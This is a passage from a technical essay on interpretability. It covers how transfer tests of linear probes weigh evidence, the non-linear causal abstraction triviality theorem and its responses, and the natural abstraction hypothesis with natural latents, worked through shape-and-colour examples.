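The factor of 7 depends heavily on the 10% rate of false passes. If overlooked shortcuts raised that rate to 35%, a pass would only double the odds that the model has recovered the variable. A harsher shift might reduce the pass rates to 30% for models that have recovered the variable and 2% for those that haven't. A pass would then multiply the odds by 15, but a failure would divide them by only 1.4.

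An experimenter also can't simply multiply the ratios from several tests. If a probe reads outline length, it will pass every test that leaves outline length intact, so a second such test adds little. Two shifts that break different shortcuts provide more evidence than two similar ones. The ratio for a single shift should come from probes that have already passed on familiar data, since experimenters rarely test other probes on shifted data.

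Estimating the real rates would require a large set of encoders, and researchers would need to know whether each one recovered the variable without relying on the probe. The bracket classifiers of Li and colleagues are a partial example, because researchers can tell which rule each network follows from its answers on new strings. But those answers don't show whether a linear probe could read the variable.

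Researchers could also build models whose mechanisms are known. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) uses partly synthetic models of this kind to study how often a standard score ranks the worse of two proposed circuits (parts of a network meant to explain its behaviour) higher. To test probes, researchers could build some encoders with a direction for shape and others that carry only colour, outline length or pixel count, then count how many probes in each group pass a given shift.

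Testing a hundred encoders without the variable would give only a rough estimate of how often such encoders pass. If 10 of them passed, the true rate could plausibly be from about 5% to 18%. If encoders that have recovered the variable pass 70% of the time, the likelihood ratio could then be from 4 to 14. The estimate would also apply only to encoders with similar shortcuts. If researchers built the set around the shortcuts they knew, the estimate would understate the rate of false passes for the same reason that a shift does.

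## Whether representing a variable requires generalization

To estimate how often a transfer test gives a false pass, researchers need to know which encoders have recovered the variable. Researchers who say that an encoder "genuinely" represents shape usually mean more than that a probe can read shape from familiar pictures, but they disagree about what else is required. One proposal is a causal requirement that changing the activations should change the output as a change of shape would. Another is that the representation should still work on unfamiliar inputs. A recent theorem shows that the causal proposal rules out very little unless it also limits how researchers may match activations to variables.

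### Matching an algorithm to a network

In one example task, a child or a network sees two shapes and two faces. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" otherwise. A natural algorithm computes whether the shapes match ($B_1$) and whether the faces match ($B_2$), and outputs "yes" if $B_1$ and $B_2$ are equal.

An interchange intervention tests for one of these variables using two inputs, a base and a source. Suppose both pairs match in the base input, but the faces differ in the source input. The researcher runs the algorithm on the base input but gives $B_2$ its value from the source, which changes the answer from "yes" to "no". She then runs the network on the base input, replaces the activations that supposedly carry $B_2$ with those from the source, and checks whether the network's answer changes too. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests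 in which the network and the algorithm agree.

Trained networks tend to spread a variable over many activations that also carry other things. Researchers therefore recode the activations with an alignment map $\phi$, an invertible function that turns the activation vector into an equally long list of numbers, some of which they assign to $B_2$. The intervention swaps those numbers and converts the list back:

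$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big([\phi(h_{\text{source}})]_{B_2},\ [\phi(h_{\text{base}})]_{\text{rest}}\big).$$

The network then completes its computation from $h'$. In most studies $\phi$ is linear, usually a rotation, so each variable occupies a linear subspace. But causal abstraction, the theory behind the method, does not require $\phi$ to be linear.

### The triviality theorem

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if $\phi$ can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task matches every network that meets five assumptions:

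- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation vector that leads to it.
- The network is large enough for the algorithm's variables to fit into its layers in the right order, with at least one activation to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

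A match means that the network and the algorithm agree on every interchange intervention.

The proof constructs $\phi$ as a kind of lookup table. There are only countably many inputs, but a real number can take uncountably many values, so $\phi$ can give each input a different value in every coordinate. Each coordinate then identifies the input, which determines every variable in the algorithm. An interchange intervention usually combines coordinates from different inputs into a list that no input produces. The proof defines $\phi^{-1}$ to map that list to an activation vector that makes the network give the algorithm's answer, and the third assumption guarantees that such a vector exists.

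So the match comes from the map, which has the algorithm's answers built in. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting. The theorem does not establish whether anyone could learn such a map from limited data, or whether a learned map would work on new inputs.

### Learning the maps

Sutter and colleagues also trained linear and nonlinear alignment maps, using reversible neural networks for the nonlinear maps. In their version of the same-or-different task, each item was a list of four numbers, and the network had three layers of 16 units. With linear maps, the network matched the algorithm with $B_1$ and $B_2$ much less well in the third layer than in the first two. With nonlinear maps, the match was nearly perfect in every layer. On a network with random, untrained weights, the most complex map reached over 80% accuracy in the best of five runs, compared with about 50%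 for guessing.

An untrained network does not solve the task, so it does not meet the theorem's fifth assumption. Another experiment used networks that did solve their task, using mechanisms the researchers had chosen. The task was to compute "(P and Q) or (Q and R)", where each letter stands for whether two items match. The formula "Q and (P or R)" always gives the same answer but has different intermediate steps. The researchers trained one network to follow the first formula and another to follow the second.

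In the second layer, linear maps matched the right formula for each network perfectly, while the other formula scored only about 0.75 in the first network and 0.65 in the second. Nonlinear maps matched both formulas almost perfectly in both networks, so they did not distinguish which one a network was following.

The researchers then tested Pythia, a family of small language models, on naming the recipient of an object. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it away, the model should name Juana. The algorithm's only variable is whether the two names reappear in their original order or in reverse. Nonlinear maps matched this algorithm perfectly to untrained models of all four sizes tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. A powerful map can thus find an algorithm in an untrained network, just as a linear probe can read almost any smooth variable from enough random features.

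The training and test sentences in this experiment were different but could contain the same names. When Sutter and colleagues used separate sets of names for training and testing, the nonlinear map failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, the nonlinear map still scored perfectly and a linear map did reasonably well. Testing on new names therefore distinguished the trained model from the untrained one without requiring the map to be linear, whereas testing on new sentences had not distinguished them.

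This is only one comparison, at one layer of one model. Failing to find a map is also weak evidence that none exists. In a check on five other versions of the trained model, the researchers found no good nonlinear map for one version that had learned the task, and they suspect they had not trained the map well enough.

### Implementation and explanation

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Atticus Geiger, Jacqueline Harding and Thomas Icard accept the theorem but deny that it makes causal abstraction useless. Their argument has four premises:

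1. A system implements an algorithm if researchers can recode and group the system's variables so that interventions on them have the effects the algorithm predicts.
2. The maps in the theorem meet this condition. They show how to produce the result of any intervention on the algorithm by operating on the network.
3. A true claim about implementation may explain little, because a good explanation of intelligent behaviour should also help to predict what the system will do in new cases.
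4. An implementation helps with new cases only if the system assigns new inputs to the same variables.

A mapping that holds for new inputs explains more than one that holds only for the inputs used to find it.

Someone could reject the first premise and say that a network with a gerrymandered map does not implement the algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard give an example that might prompt this objection. One circuit for the same-or-different task computes $B_1$ and $B_2$ and compares them. Another computes $B_1$ but computes the final answer directly from all four items in a single step. Since $B_2$ is true exactly when $B_1$ and the final answer agree, a researcher can recode the second circuit as the first. But changing $B_1$ alone in the recoded circuit requires rewiring the step that produces the answer.

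They count this as an implementation because it still lets a researcher fully control the circuit. Sutter and colleagues instead call causal abstraction vacuous unless researchers assume something about how networks encode information. The two papers disagree partly about the word "implementation", since both treat generalization as the way to tell useful mappings from useless ones.

The third premise depends on what the researcher wants to explain. For a single system with a fixed list of inputs, Geiger, Harding and Icard find it hard to see what more an explanation would need. But they argue that researchers are almost never in that position, because they observe only a sample of a system's behaviour, want to predict the effects of further training, and study tasks with no exact boundary.

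They support the fourth premise by saying that the theorem's maps are strikingly hard to learn. This is true of one algorithm in the experiments, which stores the first item and stayed near 50% with every kind of map, but not of the algorithms that nonlinear maps matched almost perfectly. The test with new names supports the premise better.

### Predicting behaviour from causal variables

If the fourth premise is right, the variables a network uses should help predict when it will succeed on new inputs. Huang and colleagues tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with five tasks and ten shifts, such as typos, translations and rephrased prompts. The shifts made the model less accurate without changing the task. Each test set contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, and each method had to tell them apart.

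Counterfactual simulation, the causal method described earlier, uses interchange interventions with a linear map. In a task like the one with Juana and Kristi, the causal variable is whether the answer is the first or second name in the prompt. If the model answers a new prompt with the second name, copying the variable's activations from that prompt into familiar prompts should make the model give the second name there too. When it does, the researchers predict that the answer to the new prompt was correct.

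They also trained ordinary linear probes to predict whether an answer was right, reading either the last symbol of the prompt or the place where they had found the causal variable. The table gives the AUROC on shifted data:

| Shift | Model's accuracy, before and after | Probe on last symbol | Probe on causal variable | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names from another language | 98%, 83% | 0.61 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
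| Factual questions in another language | 90%, 86% | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Factual questions with new worked examples | 90%, 78% | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Multiple-choice questions with distracting text | 65%, 55% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.81 |

Counterfactual simulation improved the average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. Comparing the two probes is more relevant here because they differ only in where they read the activations. Reading the causal variable raised the AUROC from 0.61 to 0.81 with names from another language, but made no difference on the multiple-choice questions, probably because the causal variable was at the last symbol anyway.

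However, some activations in early layers predicted correctness poorly even though their high interchange accuracy showed that they had a causal role. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model easily computes the variables these activations represent, whether or not it answers correctly.

Another of their methods is close to out-of-distribution decoding. They fitted a linear probe for the value of the causal variable on familiar prompts, and used the probe's confidence on a new prompt to predict whether the model's answer was right. The AUROC was 0.78 when the currency format changed in the price task, but only 0.61 for names from another language. So even a probe for a variable that the model uses may be a weak predictor of whether the model will succeed on a new input.

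These experiments test predictions of whether an answer is correct, not whether the model represents a variable. The method also depends on how much the researchers know about the algorithm. For the multiple-choice questions, which range from law to algebra, they knew only the shared answer format, and on familiar data counterfactual simulation did no better than the model's own output probabilities.

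### Criteria for representation

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property of the input. The first two, information and use, correspond to the standards of presence and use. The third, misrepresentation, requires that the activations could, at least in principle, represent the property wrongly for some input.

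Harding offers these as building blocks that different theories could develop in different ways, not as necessary and sufficient conditions. None of them mentions generalization, so a network could meet all three even if it used shape correctly on only one kind of picture.

A system's use of a representation is supposed to help explain why the system succeeds, and misrepresentation is supposed to help explain why it fails. For example, a language model might wrongly classify the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. Other philosophers omit the third criterion. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves it out on the grounds that representation and misrepresentation do not explain anything by themselves.

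The philosopher Nicholas Shea explains representation in terms of internal states that have relations to the world that the system can exploit, such as correlation, and that interact to perform a task. In Harding's summary, the task must be a sufficiently robust behaviour that learning or selection has stabilized. Representation may therefore require some generalization, because a network that gives the right answer only under one narrow set of conditions may not have such a behaviour for a representation to explain.

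Geiger, Harding and Icard also cite Shea for the stronger claim that researchers are justified in saying a system represents something only if the representation plays a pivotal role in how the system generalizes. They consider this requirement sensible when the aim is to predict unseen cases.

A transfer test checks only part of that requirement. It shows that a probe's reading generalizes, but Shea's condition concerns the system's own behaviour. Showing that a network meets this condition would also require evidence that it does well on new inputs because of the activations the probe reads.

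### Misrepresentation on unfamiliar inputs

If a system can represent a variable wrongly, a failed transfer test need not mean that the representation is absent. Harding says a shift in the inputs can cause misrepresentation even when nothing has gone wrong inside the system. Under some theories, however, such an error is not misrepresentation if only the environment was unusual.

Suppose a network trained to classify solid squares and circles classifies a circle drawn in chalk as a square, and a probe on its activations also outputs "square". To test whether the state read by the probe still has its usual role, a researcher can replace it with the state that a solid circle produces. If the network's output changes to "circle", the state still controls the output, and the error arose in producing that state from the picture. If the output does not change, the state does not have the same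 role for chalk drawings.

But this defence could protect almost any claim from any failed test. If a network learned from red squares and blue circles, a blue square may put it into the state that normally leads to "circle". One could say that the state represents shape but misrepresents blue squares, or that it correctly represents colour. Replacing the state can't show which description is right, because both predict the same effect on the answer.

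Geiger, Harding and Icard discuss a similar choice between a simple algorithm that a network follows with one exception and a more complicated algorithm that includes the exception. They suggest that the simple one may explain more, for instance if the larger system tends to correct the exceptional answer as an error. In the colour example, simplicity does not help the claim about shape, because colour is just as simple a variable and fits every picture. If colour and shape are independent in the test pictures, half of the network's states would be mistakes under the claim about shape.

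The pattern of errors is therefore more informative than their number. Errors that vary with another factor suggest that the state represents that factor. Errors confined to a few odd cases, such as very faint chalk circles, are easier to explain as cases where the state represents shape incorrectly. Even then, the experimenter has to check that the probe did not cause the errors.

### Representation within a limited domain

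Geiger, Harding and Icard use the same-or-different task to show how a representation could be real but limited. A child might succeed with shapes and faces, and be able to tell an up arrow from a down arrow, but fail when arrows replace the faces. They would conclude that her internal state for $B_2$ at best represents sameness within some limited domain.

She has to be able to tell the arrows apart, because otherwise she might fail the test even with a general concept of sameness. Likewise, if a network's activations do not distinguish up arrows from down arrows, we cannot tell from a failed test with arrows whether the network could compare them.

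A claim that an encoder represents shape should say which inputs it covers. For example, saying that a linear probe can decode shape from this layer for solid figures of any colour and size, but not for chalk outlines, is more informative than saying that the encoder does or does not represent shape. Calling the representation "genuine" has no definite meaning until the researcher says which inputs it should cover.

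An experimenter could abuse a scoped claim by narrowing its scope after each failure. If every input in the scope is a red square or a blue circle, a probe that reads colour always classifies shape correctly. Shape and colour always vary together in that scope, so the evidence that the encoder represents shape is equally evidence that it represents colour. To support a claim about shape in particular, the experimenter has to include inputs for which shape and the known alternative variables predict different labels, and should fix the scope before seeing the results.

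## What the test shows about the natural abstraction hypothesis

The difficulty of telling apart variables that always vary together also affects the natural abstraction hypothesis, which predicts that different learners studying the same system will arrive at the same variables. John Wentworth set it out in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) as three claims:

- Abstractability: for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system holds all the information that is relevant far away from it.
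- Human compatibility: these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language.
- Convergence: a wide variety of learners find and use approximately the same summaries.

For instance, a gear contains a huge number of moving atoms, but its angle of rotation is enough to predict the rest of the gearbox.

A transfer test in an artificial world mainly tests convergence, because the experimenter built the summary into the world and chose one that people recognize. Even then, if one encoder passes, that is evidence about only one learner. The experimenter also needs to work out which variable the learners should converge on.

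### Mediation and redundancy

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, offer a definition. They divide a system into parts $X_1, \dots, X_n$, such as patches of a picture, and call a variable $\Lambda$ a natural latent over those parts if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: given $\Lambda$, the parts are independent, so $P(X \mid \Lambda) = \prod_i P(X_i \mid \Lambda)$.
- Redundancy: each part determines $\Lambda$ by itself, so $\Lambda = f_i(X_i)$ for every $i$.

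In the approximate version, the parts may still be somewhat dependent given $\Lambda$, and each part may leave a little uncertainty about $\Lambda$, measured by the conditional entropy $H(\Lambda \mid X_i)$. For example, the temperature of a gas at equilibrium is an approximate natural latent over well-separated chunks of the gas. Any chunk is enough to determine the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the details of one chunk are almost no help in predicting another.

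An earlier post, *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, mentions a weaker form of redundancy, in which $\Lambda$ only has to be recoverable after dropping any one part. The general properties of dogs satisfy this weaker form even if one dog has three legs. The paper's stricter form gives tighter bounds, and a researcher can often meet it by grouping small parts into a few large ones.

The paper's main theorem concerns two ideal Bayesian learners, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to the observations $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each explains the dependence between the observations with a latent that satisfies mediation. Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever his is, if and only if hers is natural. If hers is natural, redundancy means that it consists of information shared by $X_1$ and $X_2$, and Bob's latent must capture all such information. Conversely, Bob's latent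 could be $X_1$ or $X_2$ itself, since either trivially satisfies mediation. For the guarantee to hold, Alice's latent must therefore be recoverable from each.

Because Bob may use $X_1$, a learner that memorizes the left half of every picture satisfies the theorem. The theorem therefore guarantees that the summary is present in Bob's latent but not that it is easy to read out, so a linear probe could fail without contradicting the theorem. The natural abstraction hypothesis also predicts that learners will use the summary itself. Wentworth and Lorell argue informally that a system that has to predict some observations from others through a narrow channel will tend to represent the natural latent, because it is the smallest variable that satisfies mediation.

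### Shape and colour in patches

Suppose a picture has 50 patches, 25 in each half. Each patch carries a copy of the figure's shape and a copy of its colour, and each copy is independently wrong 10% of the time. A majority vote over the 25 copies of either feature in one half is wrong only about once in six million pictures, so the two halves can serve as the parts.

In the first world, squares are always red and circles are always blue, so a single binary variable meets both conditions almost exactly. "Shape" and "colour" are two names for that variable, and the data give no reason to prefer either name.

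In the second world, shape and colour are independent. Each half still determines the shape, so shape satisfies redundancy. But two halves of a square also have the same colour, so shape alone fails mediation. The information that the halves still share is

$$I(X_{\text{left}}; X_{\text{right}} \mid \text{shape}) \approx H(\text{colour} \mid \text{shape}) = 1 \text{ bit}.$$

Colour alone fails in the same way. The natural latent is the pair of shape and colour.

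There are also worlds in between:

| How often colour matches shape | Information the halves share, given shape |
|---|---|
| 100% | about 0 bits |
| 99% | 0.08 bits |
| 95% | 0.29 bits |
| 50% | 1 bit |

If we tolerate an error of 0.1 bits, shape qualifies as an approximate natural latent in the 99% world, but so does colour.

Some approximation is unavoidable with noisy data. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) considers a random bit and a copy that is replaced by a fresh random bit 1% of the time. The two bits still share 0.955 bits of mutual information, but there is no informative variable that an observer could compute with certainty from either bit alone.

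Grouping patches makes the error negligible here because shape has only two values, but continuous variables such as size are harder. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) shows that if two normally distributed views are nearly but not exactly identical, any latent that fully explains their correlation contains about half a bit of information that one view doesn't provide. Something similar happens when two observers estimate the bias of a die from equally long runs of rolls. Adding the second run halves the variance of the first observer's estimate, a gain of $\tfrac12\log_2 2 = 0.5$ bits however long the runs are.

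### A natural latent belongs to a distribution

The patches are built the same way in both worlds, and only the frequencies of the combinations differ. Both conditions are statements about one probability distribution, so changing the distribution can change which variable is natural. *Natural Latents: The Concepts* gives physical examples. For a sealed gas near equilibrium, the natural latent is its energy. If the gas is in a piston that can heat, compress or leak it, the natural latent is the combination of temperature, pressure and density. The natural latent also depends on the choice of parts. When two pistons push against each other, only the pressure is natural across both.

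Suppose Alice and Bob learn in the first world, and Alice's latent follows shape while Bob's follows colour. The translation "red means square" works until they see a blue square. Neither has made a mistake about the first world, but the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover blue squares, because they have probability zero under the distribution Alice and Bob share.

Distributions that seem close can have very different natural latents. In *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, two learners consider a channel with a million-bit input and output. One is almost certain that the output copies the input, and the other is almost certain that the output is unrelated to the input, but each gives the other possibility a probability of about $2^{-50}$. Their distributions are only about 50 bits apart by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, but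 the first learner's natural latent contains a million bits and the second's is empty.

A more encouraging result applies to encoders trained in several environments at once. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* shows that if a latent is natural over a mixture of distributions and stays natural when their proportions change, it is also natural over each of them. Suppose one environment has red squares and blue circles, and another has blue squares and red circles. Shape is natural in each environment separately but not in a mixture of the two, where colour varies independently of shape or nearly so. The pair of shape and colour is natural in any mixture, so the theorem applies to it. If the pair's error in the mixture is $\epsilon$, its error in an environment that supplies a fraction $\alpha$ of the data is at most $\epsilon/\alpha$. This gives some reason to expect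 the pair to survive a shift to either environment, but the theorem does not cover an environment outside the mixture.

### When a failed probe counts against convergence

The hypothesis concerns what the encoder learns from its own training data, but a shortcut can also enter through the probe's training data. The table shows what to conclude if a shape probe fails on blue squares and red circles:

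| Encoder's training data | Probe's training data | Natural latent for the encoder | What the failure suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour always matches shape | Colour always matches shape | One binary variable | The encoder's data did not single out shape |
| Colour always matches shape | Independent | One binary variable | The encoder may have kept only colour |
| Independent | Colour always matches shape | The pair | The probe may have read colour, so refit it |
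| Independent | Independent | The pair | The encoder lacks shape or holds it in a form the probe can't read |

Only the case in the last row is evidence against convergence. In the first two rows, the experimenter chose a variable that the encoder's training data did not distinguish from another. The encoder still failed to recover shape in a readable form, but the hypothesis does not imply that it would recover it.

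A pass in the first two rows is not evidence for the hypothesis either. An encoder that follows shape and one that follows colour have both found the natural latent, so the hypothesis is consistent with either result. The 270 bracket classifiers of Li and colleagues diverged similarly on new strings, but they learned from labels, so they are only an analogy for learners that summarize a system.

A critic could object that this makes the hypothesis too easy to defend, because after any failure a supporter could say that the training data did not single out the variable. In an artificial world, the experimenter can prevent this by working out the natural latent from the program before training. For a large pretrained encoder, nobody knows the training distribution well enough to do so.

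### Testing across parts

The experimenter can test a prediction of redundancy without shifting the distribution. If shape is part of the natural latent over the left and right halves of a picture, she should be able to read it from either half. She fits one read-out to left halves and another to right halves of pictures from the same distribution, then checks whether they agree. She can fit them separately because redundancy allows a different function $f_i$ for each part. A transfer test instead keeps the probe fixed and changes the distribution.

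A test across parts doesn't detect shortcuts that are present in every part. In the first world, read-outs that use colour would pass the test because every patch carries colour as well as shape.

The test can also fail for a variable that is obvious from the whole picture. A commenter on *Natural Latents: The Concepts* points out that "this is a dog" is often synergistic information. A small chunk of an animal may fit a dog or a cat equally well, even when the whole animal is clearly a dog. Similarly, a patch from the middle of a solid red square shows that the figure is red but not that it has corners, so colour is redundant over small patches but shape is not. Wentworth and Lorell also use colour, that of a bike, to illustrate redundancy. The patches example avoids this problem only by assuming that every patch contains a copy of the shape. With real pictures, the experimenter would need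 parts large enough to include some of the outline.

She could also use a probe fitted to one part on another without refitting it, but this tests whether the model uses the same code for both. Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, show that a language model can compartmentalize a concept that its training data present in several forms, such as the same facts in English and Swahili. A probe fitted to English text might then fail on Swahili text because the model lacks a shared representation of the fact. The fact would still be redundant in the data, since either text determines it.

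### Composite latents

One objection to the hypothesis is that there are more natural latents than a learner can represent. Grey dogs with three legs have a natural latent that includes both properties, and other subsets of dogs have their own latents. The hypothesis therefore needs to explain which latents a learner will choose.

When the parts and distribution are fixed, any two natural latents determine each other, so the problem comes from the choice of data. Suppose every patch carries ten binary factors. By holding some factors constant and letting the others vary independently, an experimenter can create $2^{10} - 1 = 1{,}023$ data sets, each with a different set of varying factors and a different natural latent.

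Uniqueness also applies only to the information in a latent, not to how that information is encoded. In the second world, an encoder could store colour and shape as colour and whether the two match. No single linear probe can read shape from that code for both colours. An encoder can therefore fail in the last row of the table even if it has found the natural latent.

A commenter on *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* suggests choosing components that recombine across data sets. For example, a learner could derive a latent for cars from cars of every colour and a latent for redness from red objects of every kind, then combine them to describe red cars. A test on held-out combinations also checks whether components recombine in this way. The suggestion is a conjecture and doesn't establish what networks learn.

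*Introduction: Gaussian Natural Latents* (2026) reports a more precise result for normally distributed views that share many features to different degrees. The best approximate latent keeps the strongly shared features and drops the weakly shared ones entirely. If networks behave this way, a probe should find some factors missing altogether rather than all of them slightly blurred. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* proposes testing this prediction on learned representations.

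Composites are also a practical problem for researchers who look for variables without labels. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* describes models whose true features the experimenters knew. Sparse autoencoders trained on the models' activations found combinations of those features rather than the individual features, whatever the learning rate. They mostly still did so when 75% of the training examples showed the true features individually. The result shows a limit of the extraction method and doesn't establish that the models themselves used composites.

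### Worlds with known natural latents

Wentworth's 2021 plan included training learners in simulated environments with known abstractions and looking for those abstractions inside the learners. He noted that this would require an efficient way to check whether a system had learned a particular abstraction. Out-of-distribution decoding is one candidate for this check.

No published experiment appears to have trained networks in a world with a known natural latent and then tested probes for that latent under a shift. Among the closest work, Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, tested their method in simulations where they knew the correct high-level variables. They prove that the method can recover these variables, up to simple changes of description, if each has some low-level measurements linked to it alone. But they look for a model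 that preserves the effects of interventions, whereas a natural latent must satisfy mediation and redundancy. Their learner also has a structure designed to find such variables, so its success wouldn't show that ordinary networks converge on them. Benchmarks such as dSprites and SVG-World have known factors, but the probing studies that use them don't calculate which factors form a natural latent for the encoder's training data.

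The patches world would be an easy place to start. An experimenter could train several kinds of network to predict the right half of a picture from the left, with a narrow layer in between. If shape and colour are independent in training, the hypothesis predicts that every network's narrow layer will carry both, which the experimenter can check with probes fitted to independent data. If colour always matches shape, the hypothesis predicts one shared binary variable, but the networks may treat blue squares differently from one another. Networks that predict equally well in the first case but keep different information would be evidence against convergence.
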